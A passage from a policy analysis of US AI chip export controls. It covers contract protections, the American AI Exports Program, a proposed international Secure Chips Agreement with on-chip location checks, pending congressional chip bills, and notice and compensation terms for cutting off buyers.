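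The repeal changed less in practice than it might seem. Export controls had rested on executive orders for nearly 20 years before 2018, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. After the statute lapsed, presidents kept the old system running under emergency powers, so exporters already depended on the president's willingness to follow the old limits.

Some protection for existing contracts survives in the EAR, which lists "contract sanctity dates" for certain older foreign-policy controls, including those on North Korea and Syria. An exporter whose contract predates the relevant date can ask BIS to consider that when reviewing its license application. BIS decides which date applies when it receives the application. Chip buyers have no comparable date to rely on.

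BIS usually offers exporters a much narrower concession, called a savings clause. When a new rule imposes a licence requirement, the clause lets goods already in transit complete the journey under the old rule, normally within about a month. JD Supra reports that the AI Diffusion Rule, for instance, required the goods to be "en route aboard a carrier". The 30-day grace period that Morrison Foerster noted in the November 2026 rule is another savings clause. These clauses avoid turning back shipments, but they do not protect contracts. Chips that are still in a warehouse or that TSMC has yet to make need a licence, even if the buyer has paid for them.

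### A three-year chip contract

Suppose a foreign company signs a contract on 1 January 2027 for 12,000 AI chips, in 12 quarterly batches of 1,000. The chips need no export licence at that point. The first batch leaves by air on 31 January, and the others are due at the end of every third month until October 2029. On 1 February 2027 the president reports a new control to Congress, and BIS puts it into force the same day. The table shows which deliveries each rule would protect if it applied to chips.

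| Rule | Batches saved | Chips saved |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's usual savings clause | The first, if it meets the clause's deadline | 1,000 |
| Farm rule, with no national emergency | The first three | 3,000 |
| 1985 rule, for a foreign-policy control | All 12, unless the president certifies a serious threat | 12,000 |
| 1985 rule, for a national-security control | None | 0 |

Under the farm rule, the 270 days would end on 29 October 2027, so the fourth batch, due on 31 October, would be two days too late. If the president could rely on a declared emergency, the farm rule would protect none of the batches. In that case, and in the one in the last row of the table, the first batch could still arrive if BIS included a savings clause.

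The result under the 1985 rule depends on whether the government classifies the control as foreign policy or national security, and chip controls could be either. BIS gives "regional stability" as a reason for requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips, and it traditionally reported regional-stability controls to Congress as foreign-policy controls. But it has also justified the chip rules by the military uses of AI, and the old law would have let it impose them for national security. If officials had chosen the national-security section of the act, a buyer could have lost all 12 batches.

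Under the farm rule, protection depends on delivery dates, which a buyer can control. If the company had ordered all 12,000 chips for delivery by October 2027, the rule would have covered the whole contract unless an emergency exception applied. Nvidia would have had to supply the chips by then, and the company would have needed a data centre ready to use them.

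## Proposals for firmer access guarantees, and the case for keeping them revocable

Congress protected some existing export contracts in 1985, but in December 2026 it was close to tightening chip controls. Proposals for more dependable access have instead come from the Commerce Department, which promotes standard packages of American AI abroad, and from researchers, who have suggested an international chip agreement and chips whose location can be verified. These proposals differ greatly in whom they would bind and who could enforce them.

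### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program, now called American SI Exports, by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies assemble complete packages of hardware or cloud services, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications, and the Commerce Department designates the ones it wants to promote. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department named the first 33 packages on 16 November, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), and American diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu".

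The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists several benefits for designated packages. A package receives "one or more" of them when US officials judge this to be in the American interest. One benefit is priority review of related export licence applications, but designation does not guarantee that BIS will approve them. The call does not specify how many days a priority review should take, so a buyer cannot tell whether an application has received one.

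Designation therefore does not bind BIS to anything. The foreign buyer is not a party to it, because the American companies apply and the department responds to them. If BIS refused a licence, the buyer's only recourse would be its contract with those companies.

In exceptional cases, the department may designate a package in which a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supplies the largest share of the hardware or provides the AI models, but only for that company's home country. This could give a company like Humain a recognised role in Saudi Arabia, though it would still need BIS's permission to import chips.

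Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, not just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce's package illustrates the concern, because the software company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme's second phase, open since 30 November, lets companies apply for support for single deals without offering a full package.

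The Bureau of Industry and Security made public its new licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the day the department named the 33 packages. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had urged the programme to prioritise markets including Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand. The rule exempts American-owned companies, so it favours packages in which an American company keeps the hardware.

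### Meeting future controls in advance

IFP wants to make access more predictable by building strict security into large packages from the start. A package that already met the next set of controls would be disrupted less when BIS introduced them. Companies would submit security plans, promise not to move or resell the chips without permission, report any change of ownership, keep records and accept audits. In places with a high risk of smuggling, the chips would also need location verification. In return, BIS could process licence applications for these packages faster.

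This arrangement would bind the companies far more tightly than it would bind BIS, which could inspect the sites and would only have to respond faster. It might still make access more reliable by reducing *G*, the supplier's gain from breaking its promise, because BIS has less reason to stop deliveries to a data centre that its own inspectors have found secure. However, good security does not protect a buyer if Washington wants to use the chips as leverage in a trade dispute.

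IFP also recommends cloud services run by American companies, especially for countries that are not close allies. It lists the provider's ability to revoke access as a security advantage, but acknowledges that foreign governments may keep American AI out of critical operations because they fear losing access. In response, it proposes building data centres in the customer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. These measures address concerns about privacy and local jurisdiction, but the American operator could still suspend the service.

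A project can also fail even if no government withdraws permission. Microsoft and G42 announced a 1 GW data centre in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because of too little demand. IFP suggests measuring how much planned capacity companies deliver and how long it takes. If the Commerce Department published those figures for each country, a broken access commitment would be easier to see and would do more damage to the United States' reputation.

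### A Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet common safety and security standards. A new International AI Agency would help set the standards and check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Countries that passed could import the chips, and those that failed could try again.

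The agreement would need only a few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making the chips. They would begin with a registry that tracked each chip from factory to destruction, using reports from as few as six companies. Later they would add random audits and security features on the chips.

The main attraction for a buyer is that an international agency would judge its security. The UAE must currently satisfy American officials, who have not published the standard they apply. If an independent agency had certified the UAE's data centres, Washington would find it harder to blame poor security for a refusal it made for another reason.

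But the central duty of members of a Secure Chips Agreement would be to withhold chips from countries that do not comply. Belfield describes countries that comply as "permitted" to buy, which does not oblige anyone to sell to them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same imbalance, since it restricts nuclear exports in fairly precise terms but promises to share peaceful nuclear technology in much vaguer ones. To become an access commitment, the agreement would need a clause allowing members to refuse a certified country only for listed reasons.

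Even that clause would be hard to enforce. If the United States refused anyway, the buyer could prove a breach but could not easily get the chips from another member, because American export rules cover most advanced chips wherever they are made. Congress could also override the agreement in American law, as it did with India's fuel.

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme could encourage smuggling, antagonise China and create an unfair divide between countries, and expects importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent it. The agency does not exist, and building these institutions could take decades. The IAEA agreed its model inspection terms only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. The proposal also assumes that the most powerful AI will keep needing huge clusters of scarce chips. If developers could train it with far less computing power, withholding chips would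 deter fewer countries from breaking the rules.

### Chips that prove where they are

Any agreement with conditions needs a way to check compliance, and some of the checking could happen on the chip. In the location test that Belfield describes, a server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long it takes to respond. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the response arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server, because the signal travels both ways. A chip moved from Frankfurt to Shanghai, almost 9,000 kilometres away, would take nearly 90 milliseconds to respond to a server in Frankfurt.

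A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its secret key. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, since network congestion can also cause delays. A sensible agreement would therefore make a slow or missing answer grounds for an inspection rather than for stopping deliveries.

Used this way, location checks could replace some of the discretion BIS now has. The two governments could agree, for example, that deliveries continue as long as 99 per cent of the installed chips pass the check each month and inspectors can account for the rest. Both would see the same results, so an unjustified refusal to deliver would be obvious.

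Other features control what a chip can do:

- Networking limits slow the connections between chips, which makes it hard to join them into a cluster for training the most advanced models. The United States could sell limited chips to countries it would not trust with ordinary ones.
- Remote enforcement makes a chip depend on regular signed approvals from someone else. Without them it slows down or stops.
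- Multiparty control lets a large training run start only after several parties have approved it.

In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more adaptable system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate processor would check that the AI chip was following agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip. Because the parties could update the rules, they would not have to foresee every future use at the time of sale. A buyer's security would then depend heavily on who could approve an update.

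These features could also make a cut-off much easier. If a purchased chip needed a new approval from Washington every 30 days, US officials could stop an entire country's data centres within about a month by withholding approvals. A company that owned its chips would then be nearly as exposed to a cut-off as a cloud customer. A hacker who stole the signing key or blocked the approvals might be able to do similar damage.

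To reduce this danger, a chip could be designed to keep working unless it received an order to stop, and that order could require two of three keys, held by the supplier's government, the buyer's government and a neutral body. The United States would give up the power to shut the chips off alone, so it would probably agree to this only for chips the buyer would otherwise refuse.

Location checks are the closest to general use. IFP reports that Nvidia has implemented location verification on its Blackwell chips. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,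 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Both positions may be partly right, because location verification can work on one generation of chips without yet being proven as a way to check millions of them.

The features that restrict use are further off. Belfield left on-chip features for a third phase because engineers still had to develop them without making the chips too expensive, slow or insecure. Ordinary inspections and a chip registry need no new hardware, so an access agreement could start with those.

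### The chip bills in Congress

Congress was considering location checks mainly as a way to stop smuggling to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips exported to any foreign country. The department could choose location signals, but periodic audits would also satisfy the act. Rehman objects that audits have to be random or come at very short notice, because a buyer that knows the date can hide what it has done.

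The act would impose a new condition on buyers, including those in allied countries, without promising them chips in return. It could still help them by producing the evidence needed for a later access agreement.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The version introduced in the House in December 2025 would also have let Congress review licences for such sales and block them by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. A president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution. In 1980 the two houses together could have stopped the fuel for Tarapur without President Carter's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress would therefore find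 it easier to ban a class of sales in advance than to stop one the president had approved.

Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate added it to its defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it. IFP notes that the act also contained a licence exception for American companies that took security measures, so it would have made some exports easier. BIS already gives American buyers similar priority when it considers licensing H200 sales to China.

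| Bill | Main effect | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars the strongest chips from China and other countries of concern | In the House's annual defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires checks on where exported chips are | In the House's annual defence bill |
| Match Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking machines | In the House's annual defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority | Not among the three chip bills in the defence bill |

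Lawmakers had been trying to attach the first three bills to the defence bill since at least July, when Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum partly to criticism from both parties of Nvidia's compliance with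 export law.

If the bills pass, the US ban on selling advanced chips to China will be harder to reverse than US promises to supply anyone else. BIS could still revoke a Gulf company's licence by letter, but a president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China would have to wait for the ban to expire or persuade Congress to change it.

### Would unreliable access drive buyers to China?

Supporters of firmer guarantees argue that a country that cannot rely on American chips will buy Chinese ones or develop its own. Buyers have behaved this way in other markets. The UAE ordered French fighters when talks over the F-35 stalled, and India looked for other suppliers after the United States stopped sending fuel. China encouraged its companies to use domestic chips after Washington cut off the H20, though Beijing had wanted to replace American chips long before.

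Most countries do not yet have a large-scale Chinese alternative to American AI chips. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, roughly 2 to 7 per cent of the close to 11 million it estimates American vendors made. China could not meet even its own demand, and IFP thinks it would struggle to supply both its home market and large exports even if production grew tenfold.

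Chinese companies are better placed to sell small systems. Huawei and the Chinese software company iFlytek advertise a ready-made AI system with 16 chips to nearly 70 countries. One sale to each would amount to only about 1,120 chips, and IFP could not establish whether any had been sold outside China. Still, one such system may be enough for a ministry that wants to run a chatbot on its own records, and the ministry would not need an American licence to run it.

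Unreliable access may therefore do the United States little harm in large data centres at first. The damage is more likely to come slowly, as governments keep American AI out of their most important systems and pay more for alternatives. It could grow quickly if Chinese factories caught up.

### What a supplier gives up by promising too much

The first argument for keeping access guarantees revocable is that buyers may divert chips. Even IFP, which favours exporting to several Southeast Asian countries, describes the region as a major route for smuggling chips to China. A supplier that could not stop deliveries would have to keep sending chips to a company that was passing them on.

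A friendly government can also fall, as Iran's did in 1979 after buying American fighters, and a long chip contract carries the same risk.

Access that can be withdrawn also gives the supplier influence over how a partner behaves. The Secure Chips Agreement depends on this influence, because countries would have little reason to follow its safety rules if they could break them and keep buying chips. An absolute guarantee would therefore defeat the agreement, which is one of the main proposals for making access more dependable.

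However, Washington has used this influence for much more than security, linking chip approvals to foreign investment and to China's exports of rare-earth magnets. A buyer might reasonably accept losing access for letting chips reach a foreign army, but object to losing it over an unrelated tariff. In practice, the disagreement is about which reasons should justify a cut-off, who decides whether those reasons exist, and who pays if access is cut without one.

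### Narrow triggers, notice and compensation

A compromise could treat a buyer's breach, an emergency and an ordinary change of policy differently. The terms might look like this:

| Reason for stopping | Who decides | What stops | Notice | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer diverted chips or served a banned customer | An inspector both governments accept, within 30 days | Deliveries to that company | None; deliveries pause during the inspection | Nothing if the inspector confirms the breach; the cost of the delay if not |
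| War, or a hostile government taking power | The president, in a published finding that an arbitrator can later review | All new deliveries to the country | None | A refund of advance payments |
| A change in American policy | BIS | Deliveries due after the notice period | 12 months | A refund and a fixed sum for each undelivered chip |

The Bureau of Industry and Security could keep its response to a breach narrow, because it already has penalties aimed at individual companies. It lists blacklisting and temporary export bans as penalties for firms involved in evading its November rule.

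In the earlier example, a buyer ordered 40,000 chips in four yearly batches and lost the last two when BIS revoked the licence. If BIS changed its policy just after the second delivery under these terms, the third batch would still arrive within the notice period, and the buyer would lose 10,000 chips instead of 20,000. It would receive $15,000 for each lost chip, or $150 million in total, plus a refund of $400 million if it had paid for the last batch in advance.

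Under the compromise, the United States would keep most of its leverage because it could still threaten to withhold the next generation of chips. But a hostile government could keep using its existing chips for several years unless they had a remote shut-off.

The emergency clause is the easiest to abuse. A president who wanted to avoid giving notice and paying compensation could call a trade dispute an emergency. The 1985 law on existing contracts similarly let the president decide whether its exception applied. Under the terms in the table, an arbitrator could not force the United States to resume deliveries during a real crisis, but could order it to pay the buyer if the emergency turned out to be a pretext.

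American law could support such a promise to pay. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress passed a banking law that broke regulators' earlier promises to savings banks. Congress was free to change the law, but the government owed damages because it had agreed to bear the risk of such a change. A chip agreement could likewise let BIS stop an export but require the government to pay if it did so without cause.

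Congress would probably have to authorise and fund the agreement, since BIS cannot spend money Congress has not provided. Existing federal programmes do not fill this gap. IFP describes the US International Development Finance Corporation's political risk insurance as covering expropriation, currency problems and conflict, none of which is a decision by BIS. A closer model is the French state's cover for the builders of the Mistral warships, which insured them against their own government refusing an export licence. An American version would also have to compensate the foreign buyer, who could otherwise be left with a half-empty data centre even if the chipmaker was covered.
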